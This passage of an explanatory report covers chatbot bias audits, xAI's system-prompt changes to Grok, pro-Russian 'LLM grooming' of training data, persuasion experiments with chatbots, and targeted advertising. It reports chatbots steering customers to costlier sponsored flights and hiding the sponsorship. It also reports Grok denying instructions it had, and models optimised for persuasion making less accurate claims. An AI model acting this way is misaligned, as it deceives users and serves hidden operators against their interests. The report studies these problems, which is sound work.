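*n* = [(1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

| How often the assistant names the product (fair rate 20%) | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 140 |
| 25% | 530 |
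| 22.5% | 2,100 |
| 21% | 13,000 |

If the auditor knows the fair rate, 530 answers are enough to audit the assistant in the example. Usually nobody knows it, so the auditor has to compare the assistant with something else, such as last month's version. That takes about 1,100 answers from each.

The auditor also has to know which product to count. An auditor who checked 100 products at the same standard would expect about five false alarms even if the assistant were fair. A threshold strict enough to prevent this raises the number of answers needed from 530 to about 1,230.

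Narrow targeting is a much bigger obstacle. Suppose an operator steers only the 2 percent of users who live near a planned incinerator, making one reassuring fact appear in 25 percent of the answers they receive instead of 20 percent. Across all users, the rate rises only to 20.1 percent, and an audit of randomly chosen users would need about 1.25 million answers to detect it. An auditor who already suspected those towns could set up test accounts there and would again need only 530 answers.

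### What audits have found

Several audits have found political tilts far larger than five points. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 percent of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80 percent. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that almost any left-wing or right-wing preference led to one of those two parties.

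Danish researchers did something similar in early 2026 with fictitious voters, whose opinions they took from real candidates' answers to a questionnaire. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never recommended the Conservatives or two other established parties as the first choice. Because the researchers knew each voter's opinions, they could compare the recommendations with what those opinions implied.

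The most lopsided results came from the research group Convovo, which asked two models to name one candidate in each of 479 American races and told them not to hedge. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that Grok picked Republicans 92 percent of the time and OpenAI's model picked Democrats 97 percent of the time. Those figures leave out refusals. The journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, counts 313 refusals by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 375 by Grok 4.7, out of 1,437 answers each.

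Convovo used the companies' APIs, which software developers use to send questions to a model. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, so few voters would have received these recommendations directly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a similar gap in shopping advice. When they asked ChatGPT's website and its API the same question a fraction of a second apart, the two answers cited no website in common 61 percent of the time. An audit through an API is cheaper and easier to repeat, but it may describe a product that ordinary people don't use.

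Commercial audits have found that chatbots favour big brands. For *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) collected 19,200 answers to Italian consumer questions from three AI search engines. The engines cited the most popular fifth of brands between 1.4 and 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Measured tilts in feeds are often smaller. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) mentions an audit that found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors on Twitter.

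### Grok's changing instructions

In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI repeatedly changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, which answers questions in public on X. In February, users found an instruction that briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed an employee who had worked at OpenAI. In May, an employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa, which Grok repeated in public until xAI removed it from the prompt.

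The best measurements cover xAI's changes to Grok that summer. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts xAI had used on different dates. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of neutral statistics. Musk then promised to fix answers he considered left-wing. By 6 July, xAI had told Grok to be "politically incorrect", and Grok associated the left with more violent incidents.

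By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, mainly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025). So the instructions changed Grok's politics, but not as precisely as Musk might have wanted. A business version of Grok that lacked these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, which is strong evidence that the instructions caused the tilt.

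Musk sometimes announced changes himself. When Grok's answer to a question about the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation, he promised to fix it by morning, and the answer changed to "low fertility rates", according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

Users noticed other changes quickly. By 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) was reporting complaints about an instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased. The same week, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI apologised. Users also saw the next model, Grok 4, search for Musk's posts before answering some political questions. SpaceDaily carried a news agency's test in which Grok denied having instructions to consult Musk's opinions, but this is weak evidence because a model's account of its own instructions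 can be wrong. *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* explains that xAI then quietly changed the system prompt, which outsiders could tell because xAI published the prompt online.

### Whether anyone would notice a subtler change

Grok's case was unusually easy to detect because Grok answered in public, its owner complained publicly about its answers, and reporters had the text of old prompts and could rerun them. Most chatbots talk to people privately, and their operators can keep their prompts secret.

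Suppose a quiet change makes a chatbot mention one side's best argument five percentage points more often. To detect it, somebody would need to have asked the right question about 1,100 times before the change and as many times after it. This is feasible for national elections, which several teams already monitor. I think a similar change affecting a local planning dispute or a medium-sized company's reputation would probably go unnoticed unless an employee revealed it.

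Even a published system prompt might not reveal manipulation, because a developer can also change a model's behaviour through training, and no line of text would record the new preference. The published prompt may also leave out some instructions. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Convovo noticed extra, normally invisible instructions in some of its requests to Grok.

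### Propaganda written for chatbots

An outsider can try to steer a chatbot without access to its instructions by filling the web with material that it might learn from or cite. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) summarises later investigations, which found that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network apparently aimed to get its articles into AI training data rather than to attract human readers, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming".

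The main evidence of the network's success is a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard asked ten major chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. However, some of the questions were deliberately leading, and all of them were about claims NewsGuard already knew the network had promoted. The audit shows that chatbots can repeat such claims, but not how often an ordinary user would come across one.

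A smaller study that year by Alyukov and colleagues, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found much lower rates. Four chatbots repeated disinformation in about 5 percent of answers and referred to Pravda websites in about 8 percent, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. The researchers suggested that chatbots mainly cite these sites on subjects that reputable sources have hardly covered. If they are right, the network's enormous output on well-covered subjects is largely wasted.

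Neither study establishes whether the chatbots learned the propaganda in training or found it through web search. Auditors can test this by asking each question with search on and again with search off. A false claim that appears only with search on probably came from the web, and the operator can remove it by blocking the site. A claim learned in training is harder to remove. The developers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, excluded the network's sites from their training data.

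Chatbots pass partisan American material to voters as well as Russian propaganda. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) relays a *Politico* article in which two news researchers found that leading chatbots cite partisan American websites in what appear to be neutral summaries. The conversations are private, but anyone can find the websites and trace their owners, so investigators can see at least part of this influence.

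### Telling steering from unintended bias

An audit of outputs can show that a system is biased without showing whether anyone intended the bias. The Dutch authority thought the bias in the chatbots it audited came from the way the technology works, and TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* reports that the authority did not consider it deliberate. TikTok's bias in 2024 could have come from a staff decision or from software that had learned which political videos kept people watching.

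Controlled experiments can narrow down the cause. Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank, then replaced the brand on one page with an invented name and left the facts unchanged. The page dropped in the ranking, so the models were responding to the name. The most likely reason is that the real brand appeared often in their training data. But the experiment could not rule out a paid agreement to favour well-known brands, which would produce the same drop.

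*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate steering by giving ten open-weight models a system prompt that mentioned sponsorship agreements with certain airlines. A customer then asked for help with a flight. In 46.9 percent of trials, the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure fell to 1 percent. This is a better defence than the labels in the book-shopping experiment, but customers have to know to ask for the table.

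The same researchers found that an audit can easily go wrong. In an early run, their software reported that models concealed the sponsorship in 3 percent of relevant cases, compared with about 96 percent in the study they were repeating. The figure was low because the AI judge had read both the answer to the customer and the models' private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors.

Timing is often the best evidence of intent available to outsiders. A bias from training data should be present when a model is first released, whereas one that appears suddenly after release suggests that someone made a change. But that change may have been an innocent update with an unexpected side effect, so investigators need internal messages, contracts or a witness to establish a motive.

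### Who can look inside

A chatbot's operator has the system prompts, the logs and the record of every update, so its staff could answer most of these questions in an afternoon. Companies publish some of what they find. The Fox News reporter Miller quotes a statement, apparently from OpenAI, that fewer than 0.01 percent of its models' responses in real use show detectable political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because a small tilt spread over thousands of reasonable answers might not be detectable in any of them. AI companies also report on customers who misuse their models, but they have much less reason to publicise steering they chose themselves.

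Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers some legal rights to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who pass a vetting process can request internal data to study "systemic risks", including risks to elections. Other researchers can request data that is already publicly accessible on the service.

The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list on 31 August 2026, but the duties begin only in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, and that it is not yet clear how far the rules apply to conversations that involve no web search. Those conversations also have the strongest case for privacy, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. The Act also never defines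 "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to offer only aggregated, anonymous datasets. The incinerator campaign would not show up in an average over all users.

Governments can test chatbots from the outside, as the Dutch authority did, and the Commission can demand information from large platforms. The United States has no comparable law on researchers' access, according to *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* in The Regulatory Review.

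### What has closed and opened since 2024

Researchers lost free access to Twitter's data in 2023. The next year, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many journalists and academics used to track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and what researchers can obtain.

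The American government dismantled several offices that tracked foreign influence. Congress let the State Department's Global Engagement Center expire in December 2024, and the department closed its successor in April 2025. In February 2025, the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In August 2025, the director of national intelligence announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the subject. Outside government, the Stanford Internet Observatory lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional investigations.

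These cuts mainly affect the search for fake accounts and foreign propaganda. None of these bodies could routinely read people's conversations with chatbots, so the cuts made manipulation in those conversations little harder to detect.

Most of the new access is European, and much of it has not started yet. The Commission designated Reddit along with ChatGPT, and Slaughter and May says both must comply by January 2027. In July 2026, the Commission also accepted X's plan for giving researchers data and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, has already obtained vetted access under the law to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

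Even when all of this is working, it will cover only the largest services. A chatbot that gives planning advice in a few small towns would fall far below the threshold of 45 million users. An auditor could still question it from outside, but would first need a reason to suspect it.

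## Measuring whether a campaign changed anyone's mind

An audit can show that a chatbot leans towards one side, but not that it influenced its users' views. Similarly, investigators could find all 500 fake personas on the incinerator forums and still not know whether any resident had changed their mind.

Even a real effect can be impossible to detect. Other things also change people's opinions, like the electricity bills in the earlier example. Exposure isn't random either. Residents who spend their evenings on the forums may be younger or angrier about their bins than those who don't, so the two groups might have disagreed about the plant even without a campaign. Researchers can't observe what the forum's readers would have thought if the personas had never posted. They have to estimate it from other people, and the error in that estimate is often larger than the effect they are looking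 for.

### How many people a measurement needs

An experiment deals with the first two problems. Suppose that voters are evenly split and that a campaign moves half a percentage point of them, so that one side gets 50.5 percent instead of 50. Researchers show the campaign to one randomly chosen group, keep it from another, and compare their votes. By the standard used for the chatbot audits, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift, the number of people they need in each group is about

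*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²,

where *p* is the vote share and *d* the shift. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.005, that comes to about 157,000.

Not everyone in the first group will see the campaign. If only a tenth of them do, a half-point shift among those people averages out to 0.05 points across the whole group. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

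| Shift among people who see the campaign | People per group if everyone in one group sees it | People per group if a tenth of that group sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 | 157,000 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 980,000 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 3.9 million |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 | 15.7 million |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million | 392 million |

An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points either way. The change between two such polls, one before the campaign and one after, has a margin of about 4.4 points. If the campaign moved opinion by half a point, the two polls would show a statistically significant change about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if opinion hadn't changed at all. Averaging many polls reduces chance error, but it can't separate the campaign's effect from the effects of everything else that happened over the same period.

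Researchers need fewer people if they interview the same ones twice. Most voters stick to the party they favoured in the spring, so their earlier answers account for much of the variation in how they vote. If those answers explain 80 percent of it, the number of people needed falls from 157,000 to about 31,000, which is still a very large survey.

### What advertisers can measure

Advertisers have the same problem, but they have better data and a financial reason to solve it. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online advertising experiments by large American retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads. A typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. To earn a 25 percent return, it had to raise the average customer's spending, which was about $7, by 35 cents. But the standard deviation of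 spending was $75, because purchases were rare and usually large.

An experiment with two million people split evenly between the two groups would probably detect those 35 cents. With 200,000 people, it would miss them 74 percent of the time. Detecting them would show only that a profitable campaign had some effect. Telling a 15 percent profit from a 5 percent loss would typically take hundreds of millions of person-weeks of data. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports a median confidence interval for the return on a campaign that was more than 100 percentage points wide. A firm whose best estimate was a 20 percent profit might therefore have lost 30 percent or gained 70 percent.

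A half-point shift in an evenly split vote is about twice as large, relative to the noise, as the 35 cents. Election researchers are slightly better off than retailers in that respect, but can rarely randomise anything.

Without randomisation, comparing people who saw a message with people who did not can badly misstate its effect, because the two groups may already have differed. Lewis and Rao illustrate this with an advertisement that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 per extra sale, so it breaks even by persuading one viewer in 6,000. If the company aimed it at people who were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, the difference in purchases between viewers and everyone else would be about 600 times the advertisement's real effect. An analyst can try to adjust for who was likely to buy, but the adjustment has to be almost perfect.

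Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer later tested such adjustments in *Close Enough?* (2023) by trying to recover the results of 663 Facebook advertising experiments without using the randomisation. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. For outcomes such as purchases, the experiments showed a median increase of 5 percent, while the better of two statistical methods gave 24 percent. Researchers who study an influence operation usually know far less about the people who saw it. Their estimates could also be too high or too low, because an operation may target its supporters or its opponents.

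### Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, could not randomise who saw the agency's posts. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again shortly before the election, learned from a later survey how those users voted, and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds. They then checked whether people who received more of the agency's posts had changed their minds more than others.

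The agency's posts were a small part of what people saw. In the last month of the election campaign, the average feed had about four a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. One percent of users received 70 percent of the Russian material. Strong Republicans got about nine times as much as Democrats and independents, so most of it went to people who already favoured Donald Trump.

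Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and political attitudes, polarisation or voting. They estimated that the posts lowered the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. For all but one of 18 measures of issue positions and perceived polarisation, they could exclude a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the size of the shift that opinionated writing assistants produced in a single sitting.

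About a fifth of American adults used Twitter. If the posts had raised Trump's share among them by the upper limit of 0.78 points, all at Hillary Clinton's expense, the margin across the whole electorate would have moved by about a third of a point. Clinton also needed Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin to win, and she lost Wisconsin by 0.77 points. On these rough figures, an effect spread evenly over the country would not have changed the result.

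However, the interval covers only chance error. Nobody assigned the posts at random, and Eady and colleagues say their estimates cannot confidently be called causal. One percent of the panel is only about 15 people, so a study of this size could easily have missed a strong effect on an unusual few among the heaviest recipients. The study also leaves out Facebook, images and videos, and the hacked Democratic emails, and it does not measure how the long public argument about Russian interference affected Americans' trust in their elections.

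### Removing political advertisements in 2020

Researchers can run a true experiment if a platform cooperates. For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta to remove all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 American election, with other advertisements shown instead. The experiment covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Participants knew that their feeds might change, but not that the study concerned political advertising.

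The removal substantially changed what people saw, since the average Facebook user in the comparison group received 23 political advertisements a week. But it had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations or opinions of the candidates. The 95 percent confidence intervals excluded changes of more than 0.043 standard deviations in knowledge, polarisation and trust in the election, and of more than 0.024 in Trump's favourability. These limits are much tighter than those in the Twitter study.

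The experiment found no significant effect on votes, but its estimate was imprecise. Most people saw advertisements from the party they already supported. Allcott and colleagues estimated that these gained the party 2.0 net votes for every 100 people, with a 95 percent interval from −0.2 to 4.2. (A person who switches from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes.) At the upper limit, the parties gained 30 net votes for every $1,000 they spent, compared with about six in an earlier study of television advertisements. So even with tens of thousands of participants, the experiment can't exclude the possibility that Facebook advertisements were five times as cost-effective as television.

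Both parties were advertising, so much of what they gained probably cancelled out. A covert operation may face no organised opponent on its chosen subject, and it may do better in elections that attract less attention. Allcott and colleagues compare their estimate of 0.35 votes per thousand views with an estimate of 23 from a study of Mexico's 2018 municipal elections, in which Facebook advertisements told voters about the incumbents' performance. The Mexican estimate has a standard error of 14, so the real effect could be anywhere from zero to twice that estimate.

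Eady and colleagues treat the effect of open political advertising as a rough upper limit on what the Russian posts could have achieved. That is reasonable for most fake-account campaigns, which reach far fewer people than a presidential candidate does. But the limit is less reliable for a campaign that fakes agreement, because readers who discount an advertisement, knowing who paid for it, would have no reason to discount twenty fake accounts posing as contented neighbours.

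### AI campaigns in elections since 2024

No published study appears to have estimated how many votes an AI-run campaign changed in any election from 2024 to 2026. The available assessments rest mostly on what companies observed. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy quote Meta's conclusion that the effect of AI on the 2024 elections was "modest and limited in scope". They also describe Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that used AI voiceovers to praise China and criticise the West. They judge that its videos failed to attract genuine engagement despite gathering 120 million views, a count that doesn't measure whether anyone came to think better of China.

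The most informative recent study, *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026), measures conversation instead of votes. It examines Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that, according to NewsGuard, invents stories using AI personas and forged documents, then spreads them through fake news sites, bots and pro-Kremlin influencers. The study followed 11 of the campaign's false stories about luxuries, including yachts and a Bugatti, that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife had supposedly bought.

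The stories were easy to track because hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Bugattis together before. Warren and colleagues measured the share of X posts about the couple that contained a story's keywords. It was below 0.1 percent in the four weeks before a story appeared, averaged 7.5 percent in the week after, and was 1 percent a week later. Google searches followed a similar pattern, and the stories accounted for more than 5 percent of searches about Zelenskyy in the first week. The share of posts that accused him of corruption in general rose from about 10 to 17 percent, so the new stories did not merely replace older accusations.

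This is an effect trace of a kind, and it stands out because the starting level was almost zero. A shift from 50 to 50.5 percent in the share of people who hold some belief about Ukraine would not stand out this way. But the study can't show that anyone believed the stories. Some posts with the keywords came from people mocking or debunking the stories, and a person who searched for "Zelensky Bugatti" may have been checking the claim. The campaign's own accounts also added to the count, though the French agency VIGINUM found that paid influencers did most of the spreading and that bot networks played little part.

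Warren and colleagues also suggest why the earlier studies may understate a campaign's influence. Many people hear a false story from someone who repeats it in their own words, so a study that relies on records of people's feeds would count them as unexposed. If the original post moves its readers by one point and the second-hand version moves everyone else by 0.8, comparing the two groups will show an effect of 0.2 points. The true effect would be five times as large for the post's readers and four times as large for everyone else.

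A campaign may not be trying to change beliefs. In the interview that Jackson and Hendrix published, Linvill argued that Storm-1516 tries to change what people talk about. Politicians who see a subject everywhere may conclude that their voters care about it. This has some support, since research on Twitter has found that legislators tend to follow the subjects their supporters discuss. However, the argument depends on politicians changing position in response, and Warren and colleagues did not test whether any did so because of the yachts.

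### Why chatbots persuade more in experiments

Conversations with AI have produced much larger shifts in opinion than those in any of these field studies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was about 41 percent more persuasive than reading a short message it had written. The version the researchers had optimised most heavily for persuasion moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

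Voters' choice of candidate is harder to influence. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before the 2024 American election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the following year, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

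Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference in the British experiments. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and they also tended to be less accurate. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, likewise argues that the danger comes more from large volumes of plausible information than from psychological profiling. If this is right, an operator can persuade people without having data about them, as long as they keep reading.

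That requirement explains much of the gap between results from experiments and results from elections. Participants in an experiment agree to spend several minutes discussing politics with a machine, and most are paid for it. A Twitter user in 2016 could scroll past the agency's four posts in a few seconds. Eady and colleagues knew only that the posts had appeared in people's feeds, not whether anyone had read them.

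Reach matters as much as attention. If a chatbot changes the votes of 10 percent of the people who talk to it, which is probably generous, and 1 percent of voters talk to it, the result moves by 0.1 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If 40 percent of the change in votes lasted until election day, the shift would be 0.04 points, and a rival with an equally good chatbot could cancel it. An experiment that compared whole electorates would need about 24.5 million people in each group to detect a shift that small.

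In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading a voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. But ordinary campaigning would be much easier to expand.

Some effects last longer. Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss experiments in which chatbots durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by talking through the evidence. Those chatbots were arguing against false beliefs, so it is unclear whether belief in false claims would last as well once friends and news reports contradicted them.

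A campaign could reach more voters if the owner of a popular chatbot ran it, because people already bring the chatbot their questions. If 30 percent of voters had the imagined conversation, the election result would move by three points, or by 1.2 points if 40 percent of the effect lasted. That could decide many national elections, yet it is well within the 4.4-point margin of error for the change between two ordinary polls. A large hidden effect seems most plausible in this case, although nobody has shown that a chatbot's everyday answers are as persuasive as those of a model told to win an argument.

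### The case that the fears are overblown

Some researchers think the worry about AI propaganda rests on a mistaken idea of how people form opinions. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are fairly good at rejecting messages that conflict with what they already believe or that come from sources they have no reason to trust. On this view, propaganda mostly gives people reasons for what they already wanted to think. Nazi radio propaganda, one of his examples, worked best in parts of Germany with a history of antisemitism and could backfire elsewhere.

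Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) applied this to language models in *Misinformation Reloaded?* They argued that more false content doesn't mean people will consume more of it, because supply already far exceeded demand. Better writing adds little, since misinformation that suits its audience spreads even when it is crude. Personalised messages have modest effects at best, and an operator still has to get them to the right people. Simon and Altay made a similar case about elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), arguing that voters' choices depend mainly on things like party loyalty and the economy.

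The field evidence mostly supports them. CREST's *Disinformation*, a British research centre's review of the 2024 election year, concludes that Americans' direct exposure to influence operations is tiny, so any effect must come through other routes. It finds little direct evidence of effects, though it allows for small, short-term ones on less prominent issues. The exposed AI campaigns also drew little engagement, so it is unlikely that fake accounts have swung large numbers of voters in a national election.

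The argument is weaker for close contests. Suppose the incinerator towns hold a referendum in which 4,000 people vote, and the plant wins by 30 votes. If the personas changed the minds of 16 opponents, or 0.4 percent of voters, they decided the result. No survey could establish this, because detecting a shift that small takes far more people than live in the towns. A leaflet or a rainy afternoon could also decide a vote this close without anyone being able to prove it, and an operator seldom knows in advance which contests will be so close. But an operator can work on many contests at once and needs only some of them to be close.

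Averages also hide large effects on a few people. A campaign that moves everyone by half a point has the same average effect as one that moves 1 percent of people by 50 points. The second campaign could matter a great deal if those people went on to harass officials or withdraw from politics. Investigators who knew who they were could detect the effect with a few dozen people in each group. Otherwise, they would again need 157,000 in each group. CREST also notes that researchers have hardly studied operations in armed conflicts, where mistaken beliefs may do more harm than in an election.

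Few studies measure false consensus, the last step in the swarm argument. The surveys in the Twitter and Facebook studies mainly asked people about their own views, their behaviour and the candidates. A resident might still oppose the incinerator but stop saying so because everyone else seems content. Researchers could test for this by asking people to estimate what share of their neighbours support the incinerator, then comparing the estimates with what the neighbours themselves say. The question would add a minute to an existing survey.

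In October 2026, DiResta left open whether these campaigns influence public opinion, but that question may also be too narrow. The council decides on the incinerator, and if it has nine members, the campaign has to convince only five of them that residents don't mind. Even a perfect survey of the towns could then find no change in anyone's view of the plant, although the personas had secured its approval.

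## Targeted advertising and the difficulty of telling it from manipulation

The waste company in the incinerator example could have bought advertisements in the towns under its own name instead of inventing 500 neighbours. The advertisements could have shown parents the air-quality figures and promised pensioners cheaper heating. Most people would call that marketing. Residents would know who was paying and what for, but not why they had received one message and their neighbours another.

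By the definition used so far, influence is manipulation if it hides its source, aim or method, or exploits a weakness in someone's judgement. An ordinary targeted advertisement names its source and has an obvious aim, so the dispute is mostly about whether it hides its method or exploits a weakness. Some critics add that people are so used to targeted advertising that they would no longer notice manipulation in it.

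### How a platform chooses an advertisement

A platform starts with data about a person, such as the pages they visit, their searches and purchases, and the posts they pause on. From this, a model predicts how likely the person is to respond to a given advertisement. The simplest version is logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* from

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

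Each *x* records a fact about the person, for example 1 if they have recently read about knee pain and 0 if not. The weight *w* depends on how people with that characteristic responded to earlier advertisements, and *b* sets the starting level. If a physiotherapy clinic's advertisement has a 0.05 percent chance of producing a booking from an average person, and reading about knee pain triples the odds, the predicted chance for someone who has read about it is about 0.15 percent. Modern systems use neural networks with far more inputs, but they also produce a probability.

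The platform then holds an auction while the page loads. It multiplies each advertiser's bid by the predicted probability, which gives the expected value of showing the advertisement. Here is an invented auction for one space on the knee-pain reader's phone:

| Advertiser | Bid | Predicted probability | Value per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy clinic | $20 per booking | 0.15% | $30 |
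| Car dealer | $100 per test drive | 0.02% | $20 |
| Supermarket | $2 per order | 0.9% | $18 |

The clinic wins although the dealer bid five times as much. In one common design, the clinic pays just enough to beat the runner-up, about $13.33 per booking here. Platforms add refinements, such as a score for the advertisement's quality.

The advertiser doesn't have to specify an audience, because the platform can use its predictions to choose one. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements for different jobs and requested the same audience each time. Facebook's software showed the ads for supermarket cashier jobs to an audience that was 85 percent women and the ads for lumber jobs to one that was 90 percent men.

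Advertisers also upload several versions of an advertisement. The software shows each version to some people, moves most of the budget to the one that gets the best response, and keeps testing the others on a small scale. It can do this separately for each group. If pensioners click on advertisements about heating bills and parents click on ones about clean air, the two groups soon see different campaigns, even if nobody at the company predicted the difference. Donald Trump's 2016 campaign ran 5.9 million versions of its Facebook advertisements and Hillary Clinton's ran 66,000, according to an internal Facebook paper that Bloomberg reported in 2018. Many presumably differed only in small details.

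### Generating the message as well

People used to write and design every version of an advertisement. A language model can now write ten headlines and five descriptions in a minute, and an image generator can add ten pictures, which makes 500 possible advertisements. Matching each one with 20 audience groups gives 10,000 pairings, more than a company's staff would read.

Platforms had automated much of this work by late 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced that businesses could make ChatGPT advertisements by writing a few prompts. In most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or have the software pursue an outcome such as a sale, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). They can also supply "context hints" about the questions that should trigger their advertisements, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Offering Cost-Per-Click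 Ad Campaigns on ChatGPT* explains. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Meta aimed to have a system by the end of 2026 in which a business supplies a product picture and a budget, and AI does the rest.

Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT* quotes Benji Shomair, OpenAI's head of monetisation, calling creative variation "a real key to success". Covert operators have the same tools, and Meta found that some of the influence networks it removed in early 2026 had used AI to make video ads.

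When OpenAI began its test in February, it matched conversations with advertisements that businesses had already submitted. That is still some way from composing a new message for every person. An advertiser could have produced hundreds of versions, but people with similar interests would still have seen many of the same ones.

### Failing to recognise an advertisement

The claim that familiarity hides manipulation combines several ideas, and the evidence for them differs. The most literal idea is that people don't realise they are looking at an advertisement.

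It is well established that people often fail to recognise native advertising, paid material that imitates the articles or posts around it. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed 242 people a news page with a sponsored article, and only 17 recognised it as advertising. People recognised it much more often when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it used a vaguer phrase such as "brand voice". In a second, eye-tracking experiment, 90 percent of participants looked at a label in the middle of the article, but only 40 percent looked at one at the top, where publishers usually put it. Amazeen and Wojdynski later repeated the test with 738 American adults, and fewer than one in ten recognised the advertisement.

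These experiments used articles designed to look like news, so they provide little evidence about a banner for running shoes, which nearly everyone recognises as an advertisement. Clearer, better-placed labels helped, which suggests an easy remedy. In *Going Native*, people who recognised the advertisement tended to think less of it. However, Salvi and colleagues found that "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce a shopping chatbot's influence, so recognising an advertisement may protect people less in a conversation than when they read an article.

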